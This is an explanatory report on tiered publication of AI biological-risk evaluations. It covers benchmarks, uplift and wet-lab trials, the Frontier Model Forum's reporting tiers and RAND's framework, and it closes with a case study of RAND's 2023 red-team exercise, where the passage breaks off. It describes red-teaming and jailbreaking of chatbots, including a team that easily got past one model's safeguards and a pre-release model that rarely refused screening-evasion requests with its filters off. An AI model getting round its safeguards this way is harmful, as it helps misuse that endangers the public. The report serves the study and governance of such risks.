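# Tiered publication of AI biological risk research: what is published, what is restricted and what only governments see

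## What AI biological risk studies measure, and why their results are split

AI biological risk studies test whether AI systems make it easier for people to do serious harm with biology, for instance by helping someone without training to produce a dangerous virus. Most concern large language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups have run such studies since 2023 and have published only part of what they found. Publication is usually tiered. Anyone can read a summary, approved readers see more, and some detail goes only to governments or stays within the organisation that produced it.

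AI biological risk studies mainly measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with ordinary tools such as internet search. The comparison matters because a chatbot gives people nothing new by repeating what is in a textbook. Early sceptics of AI biorisk made this point, according to *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer. In the same article, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a pandemic preparedness non-profit, replies that getting the pieces already put together is very different from hunting for them and probably failing. Measurement is needed to establish how large that difference is.

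Researchers cannot run an experiment that directly measures how much AI raises the risk of a biological attack. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that information from a model is one small step on a long pathway with technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout, so researchers rely on "snapshots". The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, divides the pathway into ideation, design, acquisition, building, release and amplification. A test usually covers only part of one or two of these stages. Most tests focus on design and production in the laboratory, and Götting told Transformer that researchers understand the operational side less well. The tests do not measure motive, which may be the biggest barrier. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs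 in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

### Four kinds of evidence

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which testers score AI systems. A harmless multiple-choice question, for example, might describe a routine cell-culture procedure that has gone wrong and ask which step to correct. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, computers can usually grade them, and the scores allow comparison between models. A high score is decent evidence that a model has the knowledge, but it doesn't show that a person could get that knowledge from the model and use it. Specialists write the questions in specialist vocabulary, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong. A low score can also mislead, because scores depend on *elicitation*, which is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers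 use to get a model's best performance, and poor elicitation can make a capable model look safe.

In a *red-team exercise*, recruited people play an attacker to see what a system would let them achieve. For example, testers could instruct a chatbot to refuse all questions about growing baker's yeast, then have a microbiologist spend an afternoon trying to get the answers anyway. Because the microbiologist can follow up on a half-answer or try another approach, the exercise finds things that a fixed list of questions would miss, and it tests the model's safeguards to some extent. Its weakness is that it involves only a few skilled people. One microbiologist's success shows that the model can be made to give the answers, but it is nearly useless for estimating how often an ordinary person would succeed. It also doesn't show whether the microbiologist would have done just as well with a search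 engine in the same time.

An *uplift study* compares people who have access to an AI model with people who do not. For example, two groups of students might write plans for growing a harmless soil bacterium, one group using a chatbot and internet search and the other using search alone. Graders who do not know which group wrote which plan would then score them. The difference between the groups' scores is the uplift. This is the right quantity to measure, but most public studies with human participants have measured it through written plans and information retrieval. A good plan can still fail in the laboratory because laboratory work relies on tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by doing a task or watching someone else do it, such as recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy.

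A *wet-lab trial* makes the same comparison in a laboratory, where people handle real cells, DNA and reagents. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public one. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The first task was to dilute a yellow food dye to a series of set concentrations, and another was to keep human cells alive through three rounds of regrowth. Four of the 77 people who had leading chatbots as well as the internet completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

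Models of the same generation had been beating experts on some biology benchmarks, so the result is a reason not to treat benchmark scores as forecasts of what novices will achieve. It provides weaker reassurance, because so few people in either group finished that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and materials, and split the workflow into separate tasks that participants did not have to combine. These choices removed some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, so even a high success rate would not have shown that a novice could carry one out. Hong and colleagues caution against using their figures as a worst-case estimate, because models and their users keep improving.

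### Hazards, trade secrets and reputation

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an *information hazard* as a risk that arises when true information that could cause harm, or enable someone to cause it, spreads or might spread. A recipe that does not work is outside the definition because the information is false. Bostrom includes both exact data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and the mere idea that something is possible, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared group needs.

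An *attention hazard* can exist even when every fact is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has to find the promising options among countless others, and publicity about one makes that option easier to find. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives a historical example in which American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological programme. Some biologists now write with this hazard in mind. One paragraph of the 2018 article *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* deliberately omits citations, because the article argues that each link to a published hazard makes dangerous technical details a little more accessible to everyone. Pointing out that something is already on the internet can therefore answer some claims of information hazard, but not a claim of attention hazard. Bostrom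 points out that secrecy can attract attention too, because an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable.

Organisations also withhold information to protect themselves. A developer may not want a rival to copy a test set that took months to write, or may not want anyone to learn how badly an evaluation went. Bostrom's definition of "information hazard" includes both cases, which he calls "intellectual property hazard" and "embarrassment hazard", because it counts harm to a company. That is too broad for judging what AI developers publish, because it doesn't separate harm to the public from harm to the publisher. Below, "information hazard" refers only to information that could harm the public if released.

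In practice, publishers can have several reasons for withholding the same information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* gives misuse, proprietary concerns and attention hazards as joint reasons for keeping certain training data private. All three may well apply, but a reader who finds a gap in a published report can't tell which of them caused it unless the publisher explains. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, has one entry for how the evaluator balanced disclosure against misuse and another for legal or strategic limits on publication, including the risk that some tests go unreported. Separate entries make it harder to present a commercial reason as a safety reason, though they still depend on the evaluator's honesty.

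A case from before the AI studies shows how withholding data for safety can make a claim harder to check. In 2013 researchers reported a new subtype of a dangerous toxin and wrote that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. For that reason, and with the journal's agreement, they kept its genetic sequence out of the public databases. According to Lewis and colleagues, this severely limited the number of groups able to work on a treatment, and when other laboratories eventually received samples, their tests contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins. A later commentary added that it is unethical to impede competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives. Even if the researchers acted in good faith, the sequence they had the best safety reason to withhold was also the evidence others needed to check their claim.

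### Who reads what

Most arrangements for splitting the results amount to three tiers. Anyone can read the *public tier*, which consists of papers, summaries and system cards (the reports, including safety tests, that developers issue with a new model). The *restricted tier* is open only to approved readers outside government, typically vetted researchers, reviewers under contract or other AI developers. The only outside reader of the *government-only tier* is a state body, such as a national AI safety institute or a security agency. In the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, by contrast, government agencies are among the readers of both non-public tiers. Some material is not shared with any outsider.

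The restricted tier exists because a summary is hard to check. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that full transcripts of a test let an outside evaluator verify the reported result and catch a faulty method. But the transcripts may also contain information about specific pathogens or weak points in a model's safeguards, so the paper proposes redacting sensitive details that are not central to the result, choosing evaluators with strong security, and using non-disclosure agreements. Someone who has read the restricted material can then issue an *attestation*, a public statement of whether the withheld evidence supports the public claim.

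Governments do not see everything. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, quotes one developer's aim to share relevant information with the authorities when a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. The developer decides what to share, subject to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information". Under wording like this, a developer can withhold a result from a government, as well as from the public, to protect a trade secret.

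### Why a finding of risk is hard to publish

Suppose a red team concludes that a model gives real help with one step in making a pathogen. A sceptical reader will want to know which step it was, what the model wrote, and a specialist's explanation of why it was right. A malicious reader would want the same details, so the publisher removes them. Readers are left with the claim that the model gave meaningful assistance, which the sceptic cannot check.

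A finding of no risk is usually easier to document. If the model's answers were wrong, publishing a few of them gives little help to anyone who wants to cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, partly because outsiders need to be able to test a claim that may be used to justify releasing the model. When a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

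The asymmetry has limits, because test questions can be hazardous whatever the model answered. Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes a benchmark of roughly 1,000 prompts about bacterial threats whose release was waiting on an information hazard review. The reliability of a claim that a model can't do something also depends on how well testers elicited its abilities, so readers need to know how hard they tried. The Forum suggests that developers may be able to publish a rough measure of that effort, such as the number of hours spent. Its experts could not agree on whether to publish the elicitation techniques themselves, which could also help malicious users get more out of a model.

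If the amount that a developer publishes depends on the result, readers can infer something about the result from the amount. If a company printed detailed biology results for three models and a single line for the fourth, attentive readers would learn a good deal about the fourth. Deciding the publication rules in advance helps somewhat, and Lewis and colleagues recommend that researchers think about hazards before the work starts instead of when the results are about to appear. Researchers can also test on harmless stand-ins, like the dye and the cells in the wet-lab trial, which they can describe quite freely. Readers then have to judge how far success with the stand-in would carry over to the dangerous task.

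### Events from 2023 to late 2026

The evaluations dated 2023 and 2024 below come from the Frontier Model Forum's list of public studies, which gives years only.

- **2023:** OpenAI reports red-team exercises on biology in its GPT-4 system card.
- **2023:** Gopal and colleagues publish an exercise on whether freely downloadable models would widen access to pandemic agents.
- **October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
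- **2024:** RAND publishes the results of its red-team study of AI and large-scale biological attacks.
- **2024:** OpenAI publishes a controlled study of AI help with biological threats.
- **2024:** The US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly test OpenAI's o1 model before its release.
- **March 2025:** The Frontier Model Forum proposes its reporting tiers.
- **June to August 2025:** The research group Active Site runs the wet-lab trial with 153 novices.
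- **18 February 2026:** Hong and colleagues publish the trial's results.
- **24 October 2026:** The British government announces a new laboratory in Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).
- **6 November 2026:** Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, publish a reanalysis of the trial's transcripts.

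## Sorting findings into tiers

In an issue brief of 18 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum assigned each item in an AI biology evaluation to a tier. The brief draws on expert discussions the Forum held and presents the preliminary thinking of the Forum's member firms, which include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its recommendations are general and allow exceptions. The Forum said they might change as models became more capable, but its *Publications* page still listed the original brief and no successor in September 2026, and there is no sign of a revision between then and December 2026.

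### What goes in each tier

The Forum's starting rule is to share information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so will not create an information or attention hazard. A publisher in doubt chooses the narrower tier.

Tier 1 is public and includes the research question, the general field and the broad design, such as whether the study was a benchmark or a controlled trial. Other researchers need these to understand the work, and they reveal little to an attacker. A benchmark report should also include one sample question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus blacked out. If the benchmark itself is public, the Forum recommends reporting the methods and scores in full.

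The rest of Tier 1 helps readers judge the result. They need to know how much biology the participants had studied, because a result from graduate students may not hold for beginners. They also need the names of the models to repeat the test, example tasks to understand what the numbers measure, and enough detail about the calculations to find mistakes. The main findings are public at a high level, including benchmark accuracy, how well people did without the model, and the overall level of risk before and after safeguards. Publishers should also state the study's limitations so that readers don't draw conclusions it doesn't support.

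Tier 2, for trusted networks, has four items. The first is the full threat model, a detailed account of who might attack, by what route and with what help from an AI system. Experts need it for technical discussion, but it could also guide an attacker. The second is the detailed method, which may involve hazardous or proprietary datasets. The third is the detailed interpretation, which explains what success on a harmless stand-in task implies about the harmful one. The fourth is elicitation, which the Forum calls "model enhancements".

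Tier 3 is private. It covers specific vulnerabilities (which model someone can exploit, and how), the data developers used to make a model better at a biology benchmark, and test datasets. A vulnerability report could give an attacker a working method. The Forum cites both misuse and commercial concerns as reasons to keep the training data private, and it would share the test datasets only with people who need them to make a decision.

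Eight of the eighteen items carry an asterisk, meaning their tier may depend on the result. Four are in Tier 1: the models tested, the example tasks, the analysis and the main findings. Naming a model usually helps other researchers, but if the model gives out harmful information and has weak safeguards, attackers learn which model to use. Even a one-sentence finding can be hazardous if it confirms a new kind of threat. In Tier 2, the asterisk applies to threat models, interpretation and elicitation, and the Forum would keep the threat model mostly private if the threat were very severe. The eighth is vulnerabilities, which can move out of Tier 3 after a fix. According to the footnotes, publishers may also want to be vague about the sub-field or the participants, depending on the result.

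The Forum's advice on naming models is hard to apply when a publicly released model has a serious vulnerability. The Forum recommends naming released models, despite some added hazard, so that outside security experts can help reduce the risk. But it also recommends against naming any model with an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk.

### Who reads Tiers 2 and 3

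Government agencies can receive findings in both of the Forum's non-public tiers. Tier 2 findings go to these agencies and to trusted researchers, key vendors and other AI developers. Tier 3 findings go to whoever is responsible for guarding against the risk. For a vulnerability, that may be the developer, the company deploying the model, the evaluator or a national security body.

Tier 3 differs from Tier 2 in whether the reader can act on the information. A private company that runs the model for customers might therefore learn about a vulnerability when a public health agency does not. The Forum includes agencies in Tier 3 only "when appropriate", and it reserves nothing for governments alone. If a developer says it handled a finding under Tier 3, the public can't tell whether any official has seen it.

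### Claims that a model can't do something

Some of the Forum's experts want more openness about claims that a model lacks an ability, partly because those claims need outside review. They also reason that these reports should contain less that could cause harm, since the evaluator has already checked that the ability is absent.

That reason assumes the claim is correct. If the testers elicited a capable model poorly, their report might include tasks or methods that more skilled people could use to get dangerous results. The need for outside review is a stronger reason, but it conflicts with the Forum's decision to put elicitation details in Tier 2. Publishing more about everything else would still leave readers unable to tell a weak model from weak elicitation. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues point out this problem in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard.

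Under this rule, readers can infer something about a finding from how much detail is published. As an invented example, suppose that developers run 100 evaluations and 20 of them find a dangerous ability. Developers withhold the details in 18 of those 20 cases and, for commercial reasons, in 24 of the 80 harmless cases. A reader should put the chance of a dangerous ability at 20% before seeing a report, 18 in 42 (about 43%) after seeing a sparse one, and 2 in 58 (about 3%) after seeing a detailed one. If developers never withheld details for commercial reasons, every sparse report would indicate a dangerous ability, so reducing commercial secrecy would make sparse reports more revealing.

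What readers can infer from an omission matters little when the developer also publishes the overall level of risk, since they then know the main result. It matters more for individual items. If a research group always names the sub-field and then leaves it out once, the omission suggests that the sub-field is important, and readers may be able to guess it from the group's other work. Fixing the rules in advance would prevent this, but the group would then have to either omit the sub-field even when naming it is harmless or publish it even when doing so is dangerous.

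*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside reviewers who work inside AI companies, describes four levels of public disclosure: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. Withholding everything hides the result only if outsiders do not expect a review.

### Elicitation methods and fixed vulnerabilities

Many experts in the Forum's disagreement over elicitation methods wanted them to be public, partly because other researchers can't reproduce a score without them. The methods include "scaffolding", software that gives a model tools and organises its work. The opposing concern is that publication could help malicious users and would draw attention to dangerous abilities. Under the precautionary rule, the lack of consensus for Tier 1 was enough for the Forum to choose Tier 2, which keeps the methods from the public.

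A footnote allows publishers to give general principles, such as the use of tools, as well as the hours spent on elicitation. The hours would help readers spot a token effort, but a capable model could still look weak after 200 hours on the wrong technique. Governments face a similar problem when they share methods. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a proposal about exchanges between national AI safety institutes, notes that sharing detailed evaluation methods would let more institutes run tests, but that a leak could help malicious people elicit the same dangerous abilities.

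The Forum suggests releasing vulnerability findings more widely once the developer has fixed the problem, or after a preset time, such as 12 months. Taken literally, the second condition would allow release after a year even if the vulnerability still worked. A deadline could encourage a developer to fix a model that runs on its own servers, but it makes less sense for a model people have already downloaded, because the developer can't force them to install a fix.

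Disclosure after a fix can be much faster than 12 months. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of an OpenAI model that, with its external biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026, OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published the finding on 2 December. Every version with full production safeguards had refused the requests, so early publication carried less risk than it would have for a weakness in the public product.

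### One trial with two possible results

Suppose researchers recruit 60 people with no laboratory training and ask them to keep a harmless pond alga growing for three weeks. Thirty have the internet and an unreleased chatbot, and the other thirty have only the internet. The alga stands in for a dangerous organism. Researchers often use such proxies because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, a study of AI help with weapons could inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.

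In the null version of the trial, 9 of the 30 chatbot users succeed, compared with 8 of the 30 other participants. In the large-effect version, 24 chatbot users succeed and the other group's result is unchanged. The table applies the Forum's recommendations to both versions, using one reasonable reading where the recommendations leave room for judgement.

| Item | Null result | Large effect |
|---|---|---|
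| Research question | Public | Public |
| Scientific field | Public, with sub-field | Public, perhaps without sub-field |
| Broad design | Public | Public |
| Participants | Public, with their training and chatbot experience | Public, perhaps only as "novices" |
| Model tested | Public | Withheld before release if the result could significantly increase risk |
| Example task | Public | Public if the description is still harmless |
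| Analysis method | Public | Public, except parts that specify abilities useful for misuse |
| Main findings | Public, with both success rates | Public as a level of risk and the internet-only success rate; the chatbot rate may move to Tier 2 |
| Limitations | Public | Public |
| Public benchmark methods and results | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Full threat model | Tier 2 | Tier 2, or Tier 3 for a very severe threat |
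| Detailed methods | Tier 2 | Tier 2 or Tier 3 |
| Detailed interpretation | Tier 2, with a public outline | Tier 2 |
| Elicitation | Tier 2, with general principles public | Tier 2, perhaps with only the hours public |
| Specific vulnerabilities | None found | Tier 3 if testers found any, until a fix or a set date |
| Training data | Tier 3, if the developer trained the model for the test | Tier 3, if the developer trained the model for the test |
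| Private datasets | Tier 3 | Tier 3 |

The participants did the same harmless work in both versions, and growing the alga is no more dangerous when more people succeed at it. The large effect does make the link between the alga and the dangerous organism more sensitive, especially any explanation of which real obstacle the chatbot would remove. The researchers could publish almost everything about the alga and withhold only that link. Readers could then check the trial, but not whether the alga was a good stand-in.

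The Forum's advice is stricter. It recommends that the in-depth methods of uplift studies stay private or within trusted networks, and it makes no exception for harmless tasks. It also offers the option of withholding the model's name. That could work for an independent group testing several models, but not for a developer's system card, which is about one particular model.

With only 60 participants, the null result would support "we did not detect uplift" but not "the model provides no uplift". By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from 19 percentage points in favour of the internet-only group to 26 points in favour of the chatbot group. For the large effect, the interval runs from 32 to 75 points in the chatbot's favour. A trial can therefore be big enough to reveal a worrying effect but too small to rule one out. If the researchers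 publish more after a null result, they will share more detail about the less informative result.

### For and against a precautionary default

The best argument for withholding by default is that a group can publish a withheld method later but can't undo publication. Evaluators may also fail to recognise a hazard, and the Forum warns that safety research can unexpectedly turn up exploitable vulnerabilities.

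This caution has some historical support. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, report that al-Qaeda's biological programme relied on Western biomedical publications to set up a rudimentary laboratory, though the group never achieved the large-scale release it wanted. This is a reason to be careful with detailed laboratory methods, but a much weaker reason to withhold a trial's statistics, which would not have helped al-Qaeda to build anything.

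Withholding findings can also lead to irreversible harm. If nobody outside a company can check its claim that a model is safe, a mistaken claim may lead to the release of a dangerous model, and people who download it can keep their copies. A default based only on the risks of publication does not account for this harm.

Critics can also object that AI companies helped to write the rules for disclosing their own test results. An unfavourable result can delay a product, so the companies have an interest in rules that let them keep the details private. In the Forum's defence, its members have experience of running these tests, and the brief recommends publishing the overall level of risk and the study's limitations, either of which can reflect badly on a company. Participants in the expert workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also favoured sharing high-level insights widely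 and reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. That supports having tiers, but it doesn't settle who should decide what goes in each one.

A related problem is that publishers can withhold commercial secrets as if they were hazards. The Forum puts datasets that are too sensitive to publish in the same item as benchmarks that are merely proprietary. Both reasons may often apply together, but publishers can still say which ones do. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets AI developers redact required safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original text for five years. This is better than an unexplained gap, but its reach is limited. The law only requires large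 developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and a developer may not need to redact details that it left out of the summary.

The Forum's treatment of uplift studies is the hardest part to defend. These studies come closest to measuring the risk, and their conclusions depend on details such as how the researchers recruited participants and graded their work. If those details stay private, ordinary peer reviewers can't find the errors. Hong and colleagues published their wet-lab trial openly, and another team later reanalysed its transcripts, so openness is possible at least when the tasks are harmless. Defenders of the Forum's approach can answer that trusted reviewers could check a restricted study and publish an attestation. That would help if the developer did not choose only sympathetic reviewers and the reviewers could publish criticism.

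Regulators may see more than the public and still struggle to compare results. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a technical report from October 2026, finds that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks and report them to the EU's AI Office. Methods, baselines and formats differ between companies, and the report recommends a standard format for uplift results. Fear of the consequences can also keep findings out of every tier. Participants in the *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* workshop suggested "safe harbours", which would protect people from legal or reputational consequences if they disclosed a risk before a safeguard was in place. They thought organisations might otherwise have strong reasons to suppress the information.

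### A framework from outside the AI industry

The RAND framework begins by scoring the whole project, whereas the Forum sorts the parts of a report by type. Atanda and colleagues developed the framework for RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, and philanthropic gifts helped fund it.

When researchers propose a project, they fill in a short form, which usually takes less than 30 minutes. If the project goes ahead, they complete a more detailed form of 16 questions within eight weeks of starting and no later than the midpoint. They repeat both forms at the end of the project, before publication, to catch unexpected hazards. The forms also ask about benefits, including those society would lose if the researchers restricted the information.

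The researchers score the likelihood of harm and its consequences from 1 to 5 each, and a grid combines the scores into four levels of risk. At the lowest level, the work can proceed without restriction. At the second, the researchers publish the results without hazardous information such as the methods or sensitive datasets. At the third, they share results only with selected people who need to know. At the highest, they do not conduct the research. The Forum's brief has no equivalent of forgoing the research, because it deals only with reporting.

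If reviewers gave the large-effect alga trial a 3 for likelihood and a 2 for consequences, the recommendation under the RAND framework would be to publish the results without the methodology. The Forum's advice on uplift studies is similar, so industry authorship can't fully explain the Forum's caution about methods. Peer reviewers outside the trusted group would have the same difficulty under either scheme.

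The scores can also make a judgement look more exact than it is. Atanda and colleagues warn that a grid may put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same category, although the expected harm differs by a factor of 100. They recommend particular care with unlikely but very severe events, which include many feared biological attacks.

RAND's leaders make the final decision, though they can convene an advisory review board that includes outside experts. The framework encourages institutions to log their decisions and consider publishing anonymised cases or overall statistics, which would give outsiders some idea of how often institutions withhold research and why. It also includes one expert's warning that information is very difficult to control once it is shared with a government, even on a need-to-know basis. The Forum's brief lists government agencies among the possible readers of its most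 restricted tier but does not discuss that risk.

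## Publishing a red-team exercise without its attack plans: RAND, 2023 and 2024

RAND faced these choices with its own AI study well before the Frontier Model Forum wrote its brief. In the summer of 2023, teams of researchers played terrorists and other attackers for RAND and planned biological attacks, some with a chatbot and some without. The project was therefore both a red-team exercise and an uplift study. RAND could hardly publish the plans, so it published scores for them. It released an interim report with examples of worrying chatbot output on 16 October 2023. The final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024), found no significant difference between the plans made with a chatbot and those made without one.

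### How the exercise worked

The researchers wrote four scenarios. The attackers were a doomsday cult seeking global catastrophe, a domestic terrorist group trying to draw attention to its cause, a terrorist faction destabilising a region to help its political allies, and a private military company creating favourable conditions for a conventional war. Each scenario also specified a location, a target population and the resources available.

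Three teams of three people worked on each scenario. One team had only the internet, while the other two also had a chatbot. The report calls the two chatbots LLM A and LLM B, and each team used a different one. The main results come from these 12 teams. Some accounts count 15 because RAND added three more teams, all with chatbots, to one of the scenarios. Two of the added teams had operational experience but knew little about biology or chatbots. The third was skilled at *jailbreaking*, or getting a model to answer questions that its safeguards would normally block. RAND added this team after seeing the main teams struggle to get useful answers. In total, 45 people took part, 27 from RAND and 18 from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific.

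Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. RAND suggested that every main team include someone with a background in biology, someone used to working with chatbots and a strategist. The teams could not use printed material, the dark web or sources in languages other than English.

Eight experts then scored the written plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless), four judging the biology and four the operation. They scored the plans alone, met for two days to debate them, and scored them again. RAND multiplied the average biology and operation scores and took the square root to get a "viability" score. This penalises lopsided plans. A plan that scores 5 on one and 1 on the other gets 2.2, compared with 3 from an ordinary average.

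### The scores

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight main teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the teams without one. If chatbots made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 64% of the time. The separate results for LLM A and LLM B were not significant either. No plan reached 7, the lowest score the researchers counted as satisfactory.

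The scores vary widely between teams, and the best and worst of the 12 plans both came from teams with a chatbot. There were only four internet-only teams, so one unusual team can noticeably affect the comparison. The internet-only team in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise and got the lowest score of the four. Leaving out scenario 4 more than doubles the gap in favour of the internet-only teams.

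The 95% confidence interval for the effect of a chatbot, based on a rough calculation from the published scores, runs from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues estimate that they could have detected a change of about one point with their sample, which is roughly the difference between a plan that needs "substantial revisions" and one that needs "additional effort". The exercise is therefore decent evidence against a large improvement but only weak evidence against a modest one.

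The one hint of a benefit was in operations, where teams with LLM A scored higher than the internet-only teams (3.94 against 3.06). The difference had a p-value of 0.14, so it could easily be chance, and the chat logs did not show that the better ideas came from the chatbot. Teams with LLM A scored lower than the internet-only teams on biology (3.63 against 4.13).

The jailbreakers scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. But they finished late, so only four experts scored their plan, and it was left out of the meeting, after which the other plans' scores fell by more than half a point on average. A similar drop would have put the jailbreakers behind the best main team. According to the researchers, the jailbreakers did well because they read the published science carefully, and their skill with chatbots made no difference.

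RAND also published the biology and operations scores, so anyone can recalculate the viability scores. Fourteen of the 15 match the report. The exception is the score for one of the two added teams that knew little biology. Its scores of 3.00 and 1.25 give a viability of 1.94, but the report lists 1.25. The report also gives the share of recorded terrorist attacks that were biological as 0.0001%, but its own figures (36 out of 209,706) give about 0.017%. Neither error affects the main comparison. Outsiders can catch such errors because the numbers are public, but they can't check how experts judged the plans without seeing them.

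### What RAND withheld

The public report contains none of the 15 plans. It describes each attacker in a phrase but omits the locations, target populations and resources, and it does not match the four attackers to the scenario numbers in the tables. It also omits the experts' individual scores and most of their reasoning. It includes excerpts from only four chat conversations, with the prompts rewritten to conceal any jailbreak. The excerpts deal with spreading a disease, growing a bacterium, inventing a cover story for a purchase, and flying a drone where it is forbidden.

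The excerpts were arguably more revealing than they needed to be, because they name pathogens and reproduce some of the chatbots' advice. Mouton and colleagues defend them by pointing to similar material on public websites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That defence doesn't cover attention hazards, the risk that publishing something draws attention to dangerous information that is already public.

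RAND withheld the names of the chatbots because the researchers were interested in chatbots in general and did not want single examples to create misconceptions about a particular model. They could also have cited the risk of misuse, since one team said it could easily get around LLM B's safeguards. The omission makes it harder to assess the researchers' conclusion that attack planning was beyond the chatbots available in summer 2023, because readers can't tell whether RAND tested the strongest of them.

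Mouton and colleagues mention no fuller version of the report, so readers cannot tell from it whether a government or the AI developers received one. They thank AI laboratories for secure access to the chatbots but do not say whether the laboratories later saw the transcripts or attack plans. The work involved no classified information, and RAND paid for it from gifts and operating income. The report names its peer reviewers, including a former director of weapons testing at the US Department of Defense, but does not say whether they read the plans. It therefore contains no independent confirmation that the withheld material supports the scores.

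### Alarm in October, reassurance in January

RAND's interim report made examples public before RAND had published a comparison with information already online. RAND's newsletter *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023) described two of the conversations and said that chatbots could produce "concerning outputs" that might assist in planning an attack, but that nobody yet knew whether these went beyond what was already available. According to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, the chatbots had not given explicit instructions for making a weapon.

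Some coverage dropped these qualifications. Dark Reading's *Chatbot Offers Roadmap for How to Conduct a Bio Weapons Attack* (2023) omitted them from its headline and wrongly said that an "uncensored" model had plotted the attacks. Every model in the exercise had safeguards, and LLM A refused many detailed questions.

In January, another issue of the newsletter, RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), said nearly the opposite: existing models were not capable of helping to plan an attack. The news site DailyAI found it comforting that no team had produced a workable plan, though it also quoted Mouton's warning that future models might close the knowledge gap. Alarm continued in the press. In September, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) wrote that many headlines left the impression that AI was putting sophisticated biological weapons within reach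 of any malicious actor. These few pieces of coverage can't show how far either report moved opinion.

Both messages were based on the same conversations. The final report includes excerpts from August 2023 that match both examples in the October newsletter. By the time it was published, RAND could compare the teams' plans, and the researchers reclassified the outputs as "unfortunate" but not "harmful", because they saw nothing in them that gave an attacker a substantial advantage over using the internet. There was a case for publishing the examples early, since governments were deciding what to do about AI, and President Biden signed his executive order two weeks later. But the newsletter gave them without the comparison needed to support a claim of uplift.

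### Walsh's criticism

In March 2024, Matthew Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND had probably overstated its result. He quoted the press release for the final report, which said that large language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, but the exercise had tested only whether the models help people write a plan. Walsh made a similar complaint about an uplift study that OpenAI published the same winter.

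The public text alone shows that Walsh was right about this. Mouton and colleagues state that they looked only at planning, that laboratory work would probably be harder, and that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Walsh's article includes no reply from RAND, but Mouton and colleagues had in effect already conceded the point, which makes the press release harder to excuse.

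Like the press release, the report overstates the result. Its first key finding is that attack planning "lies beyond [the chatbots'] capability frontier", but a statistically insignificant difference between 12 teams can't establish that. The researchers think LLM A did no better than the internet partly because it refused to answer, and a refusal is evidence about a model's safeguards rather than its knowledge. This matters most for models that people can download and strip of their safeguards, which RAND did not test.

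Walsh also objected that a larger sample might have made the same differences significant, and that the make-up of a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. Readers can judge the first point from the published scores, and the report itself makes the second. He wrote that the jailbreakers were adept at interpreting the academic literature about chatbots, but the published report is referring to research on pathogens.

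His other objections are harder to resolve without the withheld material:

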